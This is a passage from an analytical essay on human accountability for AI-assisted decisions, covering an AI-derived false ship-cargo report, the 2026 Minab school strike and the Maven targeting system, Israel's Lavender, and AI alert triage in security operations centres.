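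By that standard, the analyst is accountable for sending out an unchecked claim. But an inquiry that ended there would make the analyst what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Others decided which tools analysts could use, whether reports had to disclose AI use, and how many people had to check a claim before forces moved. Thompson's argument about foreseeable mistakes applies to these decision-makers. If similar errors had already happened elsewhere in the intelligence agencies, as one source claimed, leaders could not excuse this one as unexpected.

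A month before CNN's story, Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, warned that hostile actors with simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information (Defense One, 2026). He also credited AI-enabled intelligence with making previously impossible missions possible. His warning was about adversaries, but the false ship report had come from an American analyst several months earlier.

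### How British decision-makers respond to AI-derived intelligence

GCHQ (Britain's signals intelligence agency) and the Joint Intelligence Organisation (which prepares assessments for the British government) had commissioned research on this problem well before the ship incident. In *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, a study for the Alan Turing Institute, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) asked how analysts should present "AI-enriched" intelligence to ministers and senior officials. The term covers anything derived partly or wholly from machine learning, including language models, so it would include the ship report.

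Between June 2023 and January 2024, the researchers reviewed the literature and held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They also ran a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior officials discussed an imaginary crisis involving election security. The officials received assessments supposedly based on the output of an AI classifier, but the researchers had made up both the classifier and its output.

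British analysts work under standards with a similar purpose to Directive 203. The Butler Review of 2004 found that key judgements about Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction had not properly reflected the limits of the intelligence. The government responded by creating the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, whose office sets common standards. Among other things, analysts must be independent, rigorous and comprehensive, and produce work that others can audit.

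Hughes and colleagues conclude that AI increases uncertainties that already existed in intelligence work. Model outputs are probabilities, incomplete or skewed data can distort them, and it is often hard to see how a model reached its result. Accuracy can also decline as conditions change from those in the training data. One study they cite found this decline in 91% of cases. Errors can compound when one model's output becomes another's input. This may be relevant to the ship report, in which the analyst used AI to interpret the cargo and then to write up the interpretation.

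They also describe how AI can narrow a search, so that an analyst may keep searching the same material and never look elsewhere. An early AI warning of an attack can also anchor decision-makers, influencing them even after human analysts have judged the risk to be lower. Checking AI output by hand can use up the time it saved, and judging whether an answer is relevant requires an analyst with more expertise in the subject than the model has.

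The study also warns that analysts who refuse to use AI may miss patterns in collections too large for people to read, and so fail to meet the standard of comprehensive coverage. It holds the organisation that produces an assessment responsible for evaluating the AI's error rates and allowing for them in its conclusions, so a minister should not have to discover for herself that a chatbot was unreliable.

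Officials in the study were generally more confident in AI's ability to identify events than to work out causes. They were also readier to trust AI-derived insights when non-AI intelligence that they could interpret supported them. Both preferences are sensible, but neither would have given much protection against the ship report. Its central claim identified a cargo rather than explaining a cause. Its readers may also have thought that signals intelligence supported the claim, but the chatbot had already mixed the intercepts into its answer, so they did not reach readers as the separate source that corroboration requires.

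These findings come from a small group discussing a fictional system. The researchers acknowledge that the officials may have behaved differently because they knew someone was watching. They did not cover operational and tactical decisions, such as whether to board a ship, and recommended them for future research. The exercise also did not test whether officials could tell good AI advice from bad, so it shows what made them feel confident but not whether their confidence was justified.

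The researchers recommend presenting technical information in layers. The main assessment should make sense to a reader without technical knowledge, with details of the system's performance and limitations available on request. This would spare a minister pages of statistics. But people request details only if they have a reason to, and the officers who read the ship report apparently did not know that AI was involved. The main assessment therefore has to include the most important caveat. In this case, one sentence would have been enough: "A chatbot identified the cargo, and nobody has checked its answer against the manifest."

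Another recommendation is that the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment set a threshold for disclosing the use of AI, with standard wording for its limitations, because a warning on every report that used machine translation would soon lose its effect. The ship case suggests basing the threshold on what the AI contributed, since it matters much more to readers whether AI supplied a report's main conclusion than whether it corrected the spelling.

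For training, the study proposes that Britain's Intelligence Assessment Academy first find out what analysts need to learn. Decision-makers and their staff would get basic briefings on AI and on how agencies test it. Before a high-stakes meeting that depended on AI-derived intelligence, they could also have a short expert briefing on its limitations. The researchers expect such briefings to become less necessary as officials grow more comfortable with AI. That may be a mistake, because comfort also leads people to stop checking. The briefings would suit a planned meeting of ministers better than an operation against a moving ship.

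The most ambitious proposal is a formal accreditation programme. AI systems for intelligence analysis would have to meet minimum requirements for robustness, security and transparency, and have a record of known biases. Each organisation would then use an accredited process to test whether a system suited a particular problem. This test matters for chatbots because a model that summarises cables well may be poor at recognising nuclear equipment.

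The chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee and the director of GCHQ welcomed the study in a joint foreword but did not commit to its recommendations. There is little public evidence of how many of those recommendations British agencies have since adopted. Accreditation would be the hardest to combine with rapid adoption, because an agency that repeated the tests for every new model could not easily meet a deadline like the Pentagon's 30 days.

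## The strike on the school in Minab in 2026

A check of the intelligence report prevented the boarding of the Chinese ship, but earlier in the same war nobody had caught a simpler mistake. American military records still listed the site of the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school, in the southern Iranian town of Minab, as a naval facility. On 28 February 2026, the day the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the school.

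Most of what the public knows about the cause comes from officials who spoke anonymously about an unpublished Pentagon inquiry. The fullest account is Bloomberg's, which appears in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Satellite images and the school's website independently confirm that the records were out of date. No public document shows how much the military's AI software contributed.

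### The school and its dead

The school building had once belonged to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful of Iran's armed forces. An Associated Press investigation in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that the Iranians had fenced it off and converted it more than a decade before the strike. Some pupils were children of Guard officers, and others came from local families. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images in which a wall separating the school from the base appears between 2013 and 2016. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reports that the school's brightly painted walls were visible in satellite images by 2018.

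Reported death tolls vary. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) gives the UN figure below, and Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* gives those from Amnesty and Iranian state media. Reuters reported the other two figures without confirming them.

| Who gave the figure | Deaths |
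|---|---|
| UN fact-finding mission | 157, including 123 children |
| Amnesty International | 156, including 120 children |
| Iranian state media | At least 168 children and 14 teachers |
| Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva | 150 students |
| Iranian Red Crescent | 175 |

Some reports say 168 children died, while others give 168 as the total death toll, so one version may have been miscopied from the other. In March, an Iranian-American journalist told Fox News that only sources in the Iranian regime had given any numbers (*Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, 2026). The counts by the UN mission and Amnesty are almost identical. The US government has not confirmed a figure.

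### The outdated record

In 2019, an American intelligence analyst who was examining possible targets in Iran noticed that the site had changed. The analyst noted this in a digital tool that was not connected to the official targeting database, and the remark never reached a commander. Bloomberg reported this in June, in an article that the Los Angeles Times ran as *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Other staff reviewed the building several times over the following years, but none updated its entry. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), which cites The New York Times, US Central Command (Centcom) then set the target coordinates using old data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

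The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often depends on manual updates. Congress's auditors described its deficiencies as "long-standing" in 2020. Its replacement, MARS, automates more of the work but is years behind schedule. MIDB also supplies the no-strike lists of places that American forces must not attack. A single wrong entry could therefore make a school a target and leave it off the no-strike lists.

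Correcting such a database is slow. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, American intelligence staff began updating several thousand old target records there, and the critical ones alone took more than a year. Analysts preparing for the war with Iran did not finish updating their records. According to CNN reporting summarised in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), they dealt first with mobile and more dangerous targets and left fixed sites largely unverified. This order is reasonable for finding weapons, since a missile launcher may move overnight, but a building can also stop being military.

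### How the site became a target

Palantir's Maven Smart System combines more than 150 data sources in one program, which staff use to plan and coordinate operations. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson calls it "Google Earth for war", a map with dots that show what is at each place and whether it is friendly or hostile. The Minab site went into Maven with its old classification and came out as a recommended target for the first day. In earlier conflicts, staff had needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, but with Maven much of that work took several minutes.

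The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, has boasted that preparing about a thousand targets in the second Gulf War took 50 to 100 people six months, whereas one person had now done the equivalent work for twice as many in two weeks. Even working 12 hours every day, that person would have had only about five minutes per target. Sankar was promoting his company's product. Five minutes of planning could also follow years of intelligence work, but in the school's case the mistake was made in that earlier work.

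People still reviewed the targets after Maven recommended them. The American "kill chain", the sequence of steps from intelligence to launch, has traditionally included analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. The New Indian Express (2026) reports that confidence in the site's military classification stayed high through these reviews. As with the ship report, extra reviewers added little protection if they all worked from the same wrong information.

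Three people told CNN that senior commanders set aside alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform that called for a fresh check of old intelligence. Two of the three gave "expediency" as the reason and linked the decision directly to the attack on the school (Cohen, 2026, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*).

A commander can also order target vetting, in which officials examine new imagery and any disagreement about what a target is. Military doctrine makes this step optional, but a former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it before the first day of a new campaign would be "unthinkable". Centcom reviewed its targets before the war, but The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says it is unclear whether anyone started the formal vetting process.

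Specialists in preventing civilian harm might also have noticed the school. The Biden administration had expanded the teams doing this work after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later cut them by about 90%, and Centcom's team went from ten people to one. None of these specialists reviewed the Minab site. Such a review was not compulsory but had become routine, and it would have included mapping the target's civilian surroundings. Officials involved in the inquiry blamed both the cuts and a decision to leave the team out of planning. It is uncertain whether a full team would have found the school among more than 1,000 targets.

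### Human error or reliance on AI

In March, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign told Semafor that humans were to blame. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that the base was a "deliberate target", which planners choose in advance, and had probably been on a list that the military compiled over decades. The military's AI was mostly designed to identify unknown or moving targets. In this account, analysts missed changes in satellite images, and either missed public information about the school or failed to enter it in the database. An internet search or software that compares old and new images could have prevented the strike. Reviewers would normally have used the software if they had noticed anything odd.

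In its September account, Bloomberg agrees about the old record but adds that some Centcom personnel relied too much on Maven. They expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, and investigators could not say why. Palantir responded that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence of a fault in its software. If Bloomberg's sources are right, the staff made an error of omission by taking the absence of a warning as evidence that the record was sound, when the software had not been built to give such warnings.

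The evidence for the old record is much stronger than the evidence for over-reliance on Maven. Anyone can compare the satellite images, but the claim about Maven rests on officials' accounts of findings that outsiders cannot read. Those officials were directly involved in the inquiry, though. Semafor's sources spoke before the investigator had submitted a report. The reviews that failed to correct the entry after 2019 support Semafor's explanation. Maven became central to American operations only in the year before the article, so most of those reviewers probably missed the school without using it. The wrong record might have put the school on a target list anyway, but a slower process would have given people more chances to take the school off.

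CNN's reporting complicates both explanations. If a targeting platform warned that the data was old, the commanders who went ahead trusted automated advice too little. Their subordinates may still have trusted Maven too much if the warnings appeared in another program or went only to senior officers. Telling staff to be more sceptical of software would help the subordinates, but it might make commanders even more likely to dismiss warnings.

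Maven's logs could help to settle the question if they show whether reviewers saw the record's date or any warning about it, and whether they opened the images behind the classification. If the date was plainly visible, haste and command decisions would look like the main causes. If the software showed a high-confidence label with no date, its design and people's trust in it would seem more likely causes. Investigators could also compare how many outdated sites reviewers removed by hand before and after the military adopted Maven. If they had always removed very few, Maven probably made little difference. The interviews with those involved should show what they thought the software checked, but Cohen's sources say that Centcom lets only a handful of officers see the interviews.

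In the published accounts, the school was already in the database under the wrong label, and none of them suggests that Maven mistook it for a base in an image. Maven's accuracy at recognising objects is therefore less relevant. The system identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times.

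### The inquiry and Congress

Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the strike, according to Bloomberg. The Intercept (2026) reported that President Trump told reporters a week later that Iran had done it. On 13 March, Hegseth announced a formal investigation under a general from outside Centcom and promised, "We'll get to the truth and we'll share it when we have it."

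The general submitted a report in April, and Centcom has kept it since. Cohen found that the military had also not ordered the third stage of its normal damage assessment, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency examines all available intelligence on a strike. One of Cohen's sources called this "damage control". The agency's director had lost his job after an earlier third-stage assessment contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. A US official said instead that the independent inquiry was meant to replace the third stage and took longer because the failures went back years.

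Congress has repeatedly asked for answers:

- On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked whether the military had used Maven to identify the school as a target.
- In May, Representative Adam Smith asked Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, why the United States had not acknowledged its mistake, according to Common Dreams' *US Strike on Iranian School Came After Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings'*.
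- In July, some two dozen Democratic senators demanded an unclassified account. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported further pressure on 13 July.
- On 8 October, more than 70 Democratic lawmakers wrote to Hegseth about civilian casualties in Iran. Five days later, Representative Jason Crow asked him for a publication date by 26 October.

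Hegseth's advisers had told Pentagon staff that they intended to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of its completion, but the bill would not force a release while the Pentagon still described the investigation as unfinished. In October, a Pentagon official still called it "ongoing", although officials involved had told Bloomberg that it had been nearly complete for months.

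Congress is the kind of forum that Bovens's definition of accountability requires. It has asked questions, but the Pentagon has not explained itself. No published account mentions disciplinary action. Without the findings, outsiders cannot tell whether punishment would fall on those who bypassed the warnings or on a junior analyst, who could become a moral crumple zone.

The Pentagon's inspector general has released a related review of the civilian-harm programme. According to Military Times, the May review found that staff had left or moved to other jobs, funding for a data platform had ended, and a senior steering committee had stopped meeting. Federal law still requires the Pentagon to run the programme's centre for analysis and training. Wes Bryant, who worked there until 2025, told The Intercept that the strike was a "failure in fundamental targeting doctrine and standards". His former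 job gives him an interest in defending the programme, but also direct knowledge of what it did.

### Command responsibility

American doctrine makes the military commander responsible for the decision to strike, regardless of what software prepared the target. In international criminal law, "command responsibility" has a narrower meaning. A commander can be guilty of a crime that subordinates committed if she knew or should have known about it and failed to prevent or punish it. The rule applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. A targeting officer who honestly and reasonably believed that the school was a naval facility may not have committed one, in which case his commander could not be liable under this rule for his actions.

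The commander's own failure to check may still be unlawful. A UN fact-finding mission on Iran concluded in September that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that this "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, because it was directed at a civilian building. Commanders who had been told, as CNN reported, that their records were years old had reason to expect mistakes, even if they did not know that this building was a school. But a criminal court would need more than reasonable grounds to convict, and the mission cannot punish anyone.

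Commanders who rely on AI still bear both forms of responsibility, though it can be harder to establish what they knew. A commander who reasonably believed that Maven checked the age of its data has a better excuse than one who knew it did not. Military organisations could prevent this uncertainty by stating in writing what their software checks and having commanders confirm that they have read it. At Minab, the contract's terms apparently differed from what users expected, and people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that such differences are common.

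### Whether Directive 3000.09 applies

The Pentagon's best-known rule on autonomy is Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Maven does not launch anything, and a planning program that serves a whole headquarters is hard to describe as part of a particular missile, so the most natural reading is that the directive does not cover it. One could argue otherwise, because the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as suggesting targets to an operator.

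Even a directive that clearly covered Maven might not have prevented the strike. As far as anyone has reported, people approved the target and ordered the launch. David Petraeus, a retired general who once ran Centcom, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but this was his own assessment, not a finding. The officers could exercise judgement and still be wrong, because nobody had given them the right facts. The 2024 national security framework addresses this problem more directly because its rules cover AI advice, but it may no longer apply.

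Witnesses discussed this gap at a September hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US Congress. Anna Mysyshyn, who researches the governance of AI in Ukraine, said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She wanted tests of AI systems to include realistic time pressure. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, called for more AI education across the armed forces and special training for targeting and intelligence staff. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty proposed that the Pentagon's annual report on civilian casualties state whether AI was involved. The law does not specifically require this now, so Congress could receive a complete report on a strike like the one in Minab without learning that Maven had recommended the target.

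The military would also have to train more targeting specialists, because teaching the current ones about AI will not help much if there are too few of them to look at the targets. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told Bloomberg that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that he could barely find people for targeting jobs in 2017. He saw no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

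### More AI to check the intelligence

Centcom, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the software. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The military also uses more public information and has tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new functions have already caught some anomalies.

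These changes address the cause that Semafor and Bloomberg agree on. A program that compared the database with online maps or business listings would probably have found this school, and could run the same check on a thousand targets without fatigue. The objection is that staff would have another automated system to trust. Before the strike, some of them wrongly assumed that Maven would warn them about old data. Now that it does, they have more reason to treat the absence of a warning as approval.

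How much this matters depends on what share of outdated records the new software check finds. Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposed targets have outdated records and reviewers alone find half of them, so ten get through. If the software finds 80%, only four get through even if the reviewers stop looking, and two if they still find half of the rest. If the software finds only 40% and the reviewers stop looking, 12 get through, which is worse than having no software. Nobody has published the real rates. Centcom could estimate them by planting outdated records in a practice target list and counting how many the software and the reviewers each find.

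The school was also unusually easy to identify. It had a website and a painted playground, while a clinic that opened last month in a former barracks may have neither. Maven cannot correct entries in MIDB, so a wrong entry that it flags today could still mislead someone who uses the database tomorrow. Another warning also would not have helped if commanders had set it aside like the earlier ones. A stricter rule would keep any target with an outdated record off the strike list until a named officer had looked at a recent image and signed for the target.

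### Maven in Somalia

The Minab strike alone cannot show whether AI makes civilian deaths more or less common. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told the September hearing that the Pentagon should collect data on how accurately AI-assisted systems identify targets. In November, the monitoring group Airwars published *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which examined older strikes in Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven's image-recognition software in December 2017. According to the headline, civilian harm increased after the software was introduced, but the subtitle makes the weaker claim that there is no evidence of a reduction.

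Comparing the years before and after 2017 cannot isolate Maven's effect, because the whole American campaign in Somalia changed at about the same time. According to The Nation's *Trump’s Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault*, American forces carried out 48 strikes there during Obama's eight years as president and 219 during Trump's first four-year term, or about nine times as many per year. The increase in strikes alone could easily have raised total civilian harm, even if each strike had become safer. Researchers would need to compare the harm per strike, with and without Maven, for similar targets, but the number of strikes that used Maven's algorithms remains classified.

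The casualty figures are disputed too. In early 2020, US Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian deaths in Somalia from more than a decade of attacks, while Airwars estimated far more. The Intercept (2020) obtained internal documents in which the command had tracked reports of at least 18 civilians killed or wounded in the first half of 2019. The official count is hard to believe, although a count that accepts too many unconfirmed reports would exaggerate the harm.

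Shabibi also describes a 2019 strike in Syria that shows a different way AI advice can cause harm. During the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm workers on their way home. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is true, Maven detected the vehicle correctly, but people misjudged who was inside. A better detector would not have prevented that mistake, and without the detector the men might have driven past unnoticed.

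### The dispute over Lavender

Israel's Lavender system is an example of AI itself producing the claim that someone is a legitimate target. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male, although they knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. If Lavender marked 37,000 people and was wrong about 10% of them, about 3,700 people would have been marked wrongly.

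The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Abraham's sources are anonymous, like Bloomberg's, and no outsider has been able to inspect the system. The two sides might partly be describing different things, since written rules can require an independent examination that officers under pressure skip.

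In Minab, a person could have found the error with a recent photograph or an internet search. If Abraham's account is right, Lavender's output was much harder to check, because a photograph cannot show whether a man belongs to an armed group. A reviewer with 20 seconds would have had almost nothing besides the system's classification to judge by. The strike experiment with Israeli personnel suggests that people do not automatically defer to such a system, but its participants were not reviewing thousands of names during a war, with commanders waiting for the next target.

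## AI assistants that sort alerts in security operations centres

Like the officers who checked Lavender's targets, analysts in a security operations centre work through long lists with little time for each case. But they can look up much more of the evidence themselves, and can reopen an alert if they discover a mistake in time. AI now assists with nearly every step of this work. Field research suggests that analysts catch some of the AI's false alarms, but provides little evidence on whether they would notice an attack that the AI had dismissed.

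### The path of an alert

Suppose a laptop contacts a server abroad, and the traffic matches a detection rule for malware. The resulting alert goes to the security information and event management system (SIEM), which collects logs from across the network. A machine-learning model may score the alert by how likely it is to indicate an attack, and other software may group it with earlier alerts from the same laptop.

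An analyst then has to find out what happened. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, describe a university SOC where this takes four kinds of lookup. The analyst checks the foreign address with services that track malicious addresses, searches the SIEM for the internal address that contacted it, finds out which device was using that internal address at the time, and identifies the device's owner. Analysts there spend much of a shift copying values between browser tabs and little of it making judgements.

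A language model can do these lookups, summarise the results, give a verdict and recommend a response, such as disconnecting the laptop. In some SOCs, software also carries out the response. Otherwise the analyst decides, and either closes the alert with a short report or passes it to a more senior colleague. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and Ozawa, 2026) reviewed 119 publications and found AI used at four stages: filtering alerts, triaging them, correlating related ones, and adding context with generative AI.

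Whether analysts can notice an AI's mistakes depends on the stage at which it is used. They can compare a wrong summary with the logs, but may never see an alert that a filter has removed. *CORTEX* (2025) describes a system called AACT that imitates analysts' past actions, closing benign alerts automatically and escalating critical ones. AACT's developers report that it reduces workload and misses few attacks. But such a system also learns analysts' mistakes. If they have routinely closed a kind of alert that is occasionally an attack, the system will close those alerts faster than they did.

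### A day with 10,000 alerts

Suppose a security operations centre receives 10,000 alerts in a day, 20 of them caused by real intrusions. Its AI tool flags 95% of the real ones and 2% of the benign ones.

| | Real | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 19 | about 200 | about 219 |
| Not flagged | 1 | about 9,780 | about 9,781 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

Only about 9% of the flagged alerts are real, because real threats are rare, as they were for the Patriot crews. The tool is still very useful because it reduces the number of alerts analysts have to check. At ten minutes per alert, checking all 10,000 would take 1,667 hours, while checking the 219 flagged alerts takes about 36 hours, or five analyst shifts.

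These numbers are invented, but real queues have similar problems. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) cites a global study in which SOC teams received 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them. Different passages of the paper put the share of false positives at 80%, 90% and up to 99%, so any single figure deserves caution.

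The table also assumes that analysts recognise all 19 real intrusions among the flagged alerts. If they wrongly close one in five of them, they miss about four, while the tool missed only one. This could easily happen to analysts who find nothing in ten out of eleven flagged alerts. *CORTEX* cites the breach at the American retailer Target, where security products had raised alerts but the company was overwhelmed by noise.

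Reducing false alarms may therefore help more than detecting a few more attacks. If its detection rate rose from 95% to 99%, the tool would flag less than one extra intrusion a day. Cutting its false-alarm rate from 2% to 1% would shrink the queue to about 119 alerts, 16% of them real, and give analysts almost twice as long for each alert.

### When an alert is worth escalating

A SOC can decide how cautious to be by comparing the costs of its two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is real, C_fa the cost of escalating a benign alert and C_miss the cost of closing a real one. Escalating has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_fa, because it is a mistake only if the alert is benign. Closing has an expected cost of *p* × C_miss. Escalating is therefore cheaper when *p* × C_miss is greater than (1 − *p*) × C_fa, which rearranges to:

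*p* > C_fa / (C_fa + C_miss)

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or 9.1%. In the example, a flagged alert has an 8.7% chance of being real, so under the rule the SOC would close all 219. Missing the 19 intrusions would do 190 units of harm, while escalating every alert would do 200. The conclusion sounds absurd because ten to one is far too low a ratio when a false alarm takes ten minutes and a miss might mean losing a customer database. At 1,000 to one, the threshold falls to 0.1%, and the SOC should investigate every flagged alert.

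Each unflagged alert has about a 0.01% chance of being real. According to the rule, investigating one is still worthwhile if a miss costs more than about 9,780 times as much as a false alarm. If a false alarm takes up ten minutes of an analyst's time, at a cost of $10, a miss would have to cost more than about $98,000, which is not much for a serious breach. But investigating all the unflagged alerts would take another 1,630 hours a day.

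The rule gives this impractical answer because it is applied to each alert separately. In an overloaded SOC, every extra investigation takes time from another, so a false alarm costs more as the queue grows. A missed attack can also cost less than a whole breach, because the intruder may set off further alerts. The rule is therefore better for ranking alerts, or for judging whether more analysts would pay for themselves, than for deciding how many alerts to investigate on a busy night.

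Different responses also need different thresholds. Sending a benign alert to an analyst does little harm. Automatically shutting down a hospital's patient-record server might do as much harm as the attack, in which case the threshold for a shutdown would be a 50% chance that the alert is real. An alert with a 20% chance of being real should then go to an analyst without triggering a shutdown.

### What security managers would delegate

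*Navigating Autonomy* (Roch, Sievers and colleagues, 2024) found similar reasoning in interviews with 27 experts from 23 organisations, including 16 CISOs, conducted between November 2023 and January 2024. The experts were generally happy to have AI monitor networks and search for anomalies, but wanted people to handle crisis communication and decisions that depend on an organisation's circumstances.

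They liked the idea of automatic responses to attacks, but many were unsure how much freedom to give the software. They considered whether a mistake would affect one workstation or the whole company, and whether someone could reverse it. If an attack would be expensive and the response could be undone, they would rather have software act too quickly than have a person hesitate. Under the cost rule, being able to undo an action lowers C_fa, which justifies acting on weaker evidence.

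Seven of the experts said they did not trust AI, and many of the others set conditions for trusting it. They wanted to see how a tool had reached its result and what data its developers had used. Some wanted it to always make the same decision in the same circumstances, but the nuclear benchmark showed that language models often fail to do this.

The experts also expected to check AI less as they saw it produce good results. That is sensible if those results are representative, but it can also lead people to check too little to catch the errors the system still makes. The interviews recorded only expectations, so, like Lushenko's survey of military officers, they can't show whether the managers would stop checking too soon.

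### Confidence scores tied to costs

An analyst who sees a 20% chance that an alert is malicious may close it because 20% sounds low, although under the cost rule she should usually escalate it. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, propose a display that would first calibrate the scores, so that about 20% of alerts scored 20% really are malicious. It would then label each alert with its uncertainty and use the cost rule to recommend escalating or closing it.

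The researchers tested the idea with two standard detection models on UNSW-NB15, a public collection of network traffic containing known attacks. They assumed a fixed rule for how people would respond to each display, and no analysts took part.

| Assumed rule for escalating | Logistic regression: attacks missed | Logistic regression: false alarms | Random forest: attacks missed | Random forest: false alarms |
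|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated score of at least 50% | 23,693 | 12,959 | 27,400 | 12,034 |
| Uncalibrated score of at least 70% | 32,490 | 9,285 | 27,509 | 7,681 |
| Calibrated score of at least 9.1% | 2,286 | 20,396 | 77 | 18,007 |

With a miss weighted ten times as heavily as a false alarm, the proposed display cut the weighted total of errors to about a sixth of the total under the 50% rule for one model, and to about a fifteenth for the other. This mostly confirms that a SOC misses fewer attacks if it escalates many more alerts. The comparison both changes the threshold and calibrates the scores, so it doesn't show how much the calibration helped.

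The 70% rule represents analysts who misread the raw scores, but Chowdhury and Tanvir chose that number themselves and did not observe anyone using it. They conclude that such misplaced trust makes triage worse, yet for the random forest, the 70% rule had a slightly lower total cost than the 50% rule. A further safety rule escalates uncertain alerts, those scoring between 45% and 55%, even if they fall below the threshold. This rule could not affect the results because the threshold was 9.1%, so those alerts were already being escalated.

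The data also contained at least 32,490 attacks, since that is the most that any version missed. Attacks are rare in an ordinary queue, so scores calibrated on such data would be much too high there until someone adjusted them. Chowdhury and Tanvir have planned a study in which 25 students and 15 practitioners would sort the same alerts with each display, which would be the first test of whether the design changes what people do.

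### What analysts ask language models

Some analysts already consult chatbots while they work. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent over ten months. The analysts worked for the security company eSentire in Ireland and Canada and used ChatGPT-4, according to SC Media UK's *LLM Research Determines Usability in SOCs*. They mostly asked for help with routine tasks, such as interpreting technical alerts, analysing malware and editing reports, and kept the important judgements for themselves. CSIRO, the Australian science agency that led the research, adds in its summary, *AI cybersecurity study*, that they preferred evidence and context to help them make their own decisions.

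This is reassuring, but a log of questions does not show what analysts did with the answers. The chatbot can influence a verdict even when nobody asks it for one. For example, an analyst who asks what a command does, and reads that it belongs to a routine software update, can conclude that the alert is benign. Use was also light, at about seven queries per analyst per month, so the study cannot show how people behave when they consult AI on every alert.

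Banstola and colleagues cite a study by Kramer and others, with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which summaries that AI wrote alone often contained errors or left out critical details. When analysts and AI wrote them together, the work took less effort and the summaries were easier to read.

### An AI companion in a working SOC

Banstola and colleagues observed much heavier use. Over about 14 months, two doctoral students worked regular shifts in the university SOC and built an assistant, the Companion, based on the routine they had learned. It did the four kinds of lookup and drafted a report in the SOC's usual format. It ran on the SOC's own hardware, mainly with the open model GLM-4.7-Flash, so sensitive data did not have to leave the network. Its tools could only read information, so it could not close alerts, disable accounts or change other systems.

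The SOC's managers chose experienced analysts for the trial because they were more likely to notice mistakes. Six analysts used the Companion on 108 alerts between late April and the end of July 2026, and three of them handled 100 of the alerts.

Analysts hardly used the Companion at first. Its drafts gave the results of lookups as text, which a language model can invent, and one analyst insisted on repeating the lookups by hand. The researchers then had the software attach a screenshot of each page it consulted. The model could not produce images, so the screenshots were good evidence of what the services had returned. Analysts had used the Companion for only three alerts in the four weeks before this change, but they used it for 48% of the SOC's alerts in the last four weeks charted.

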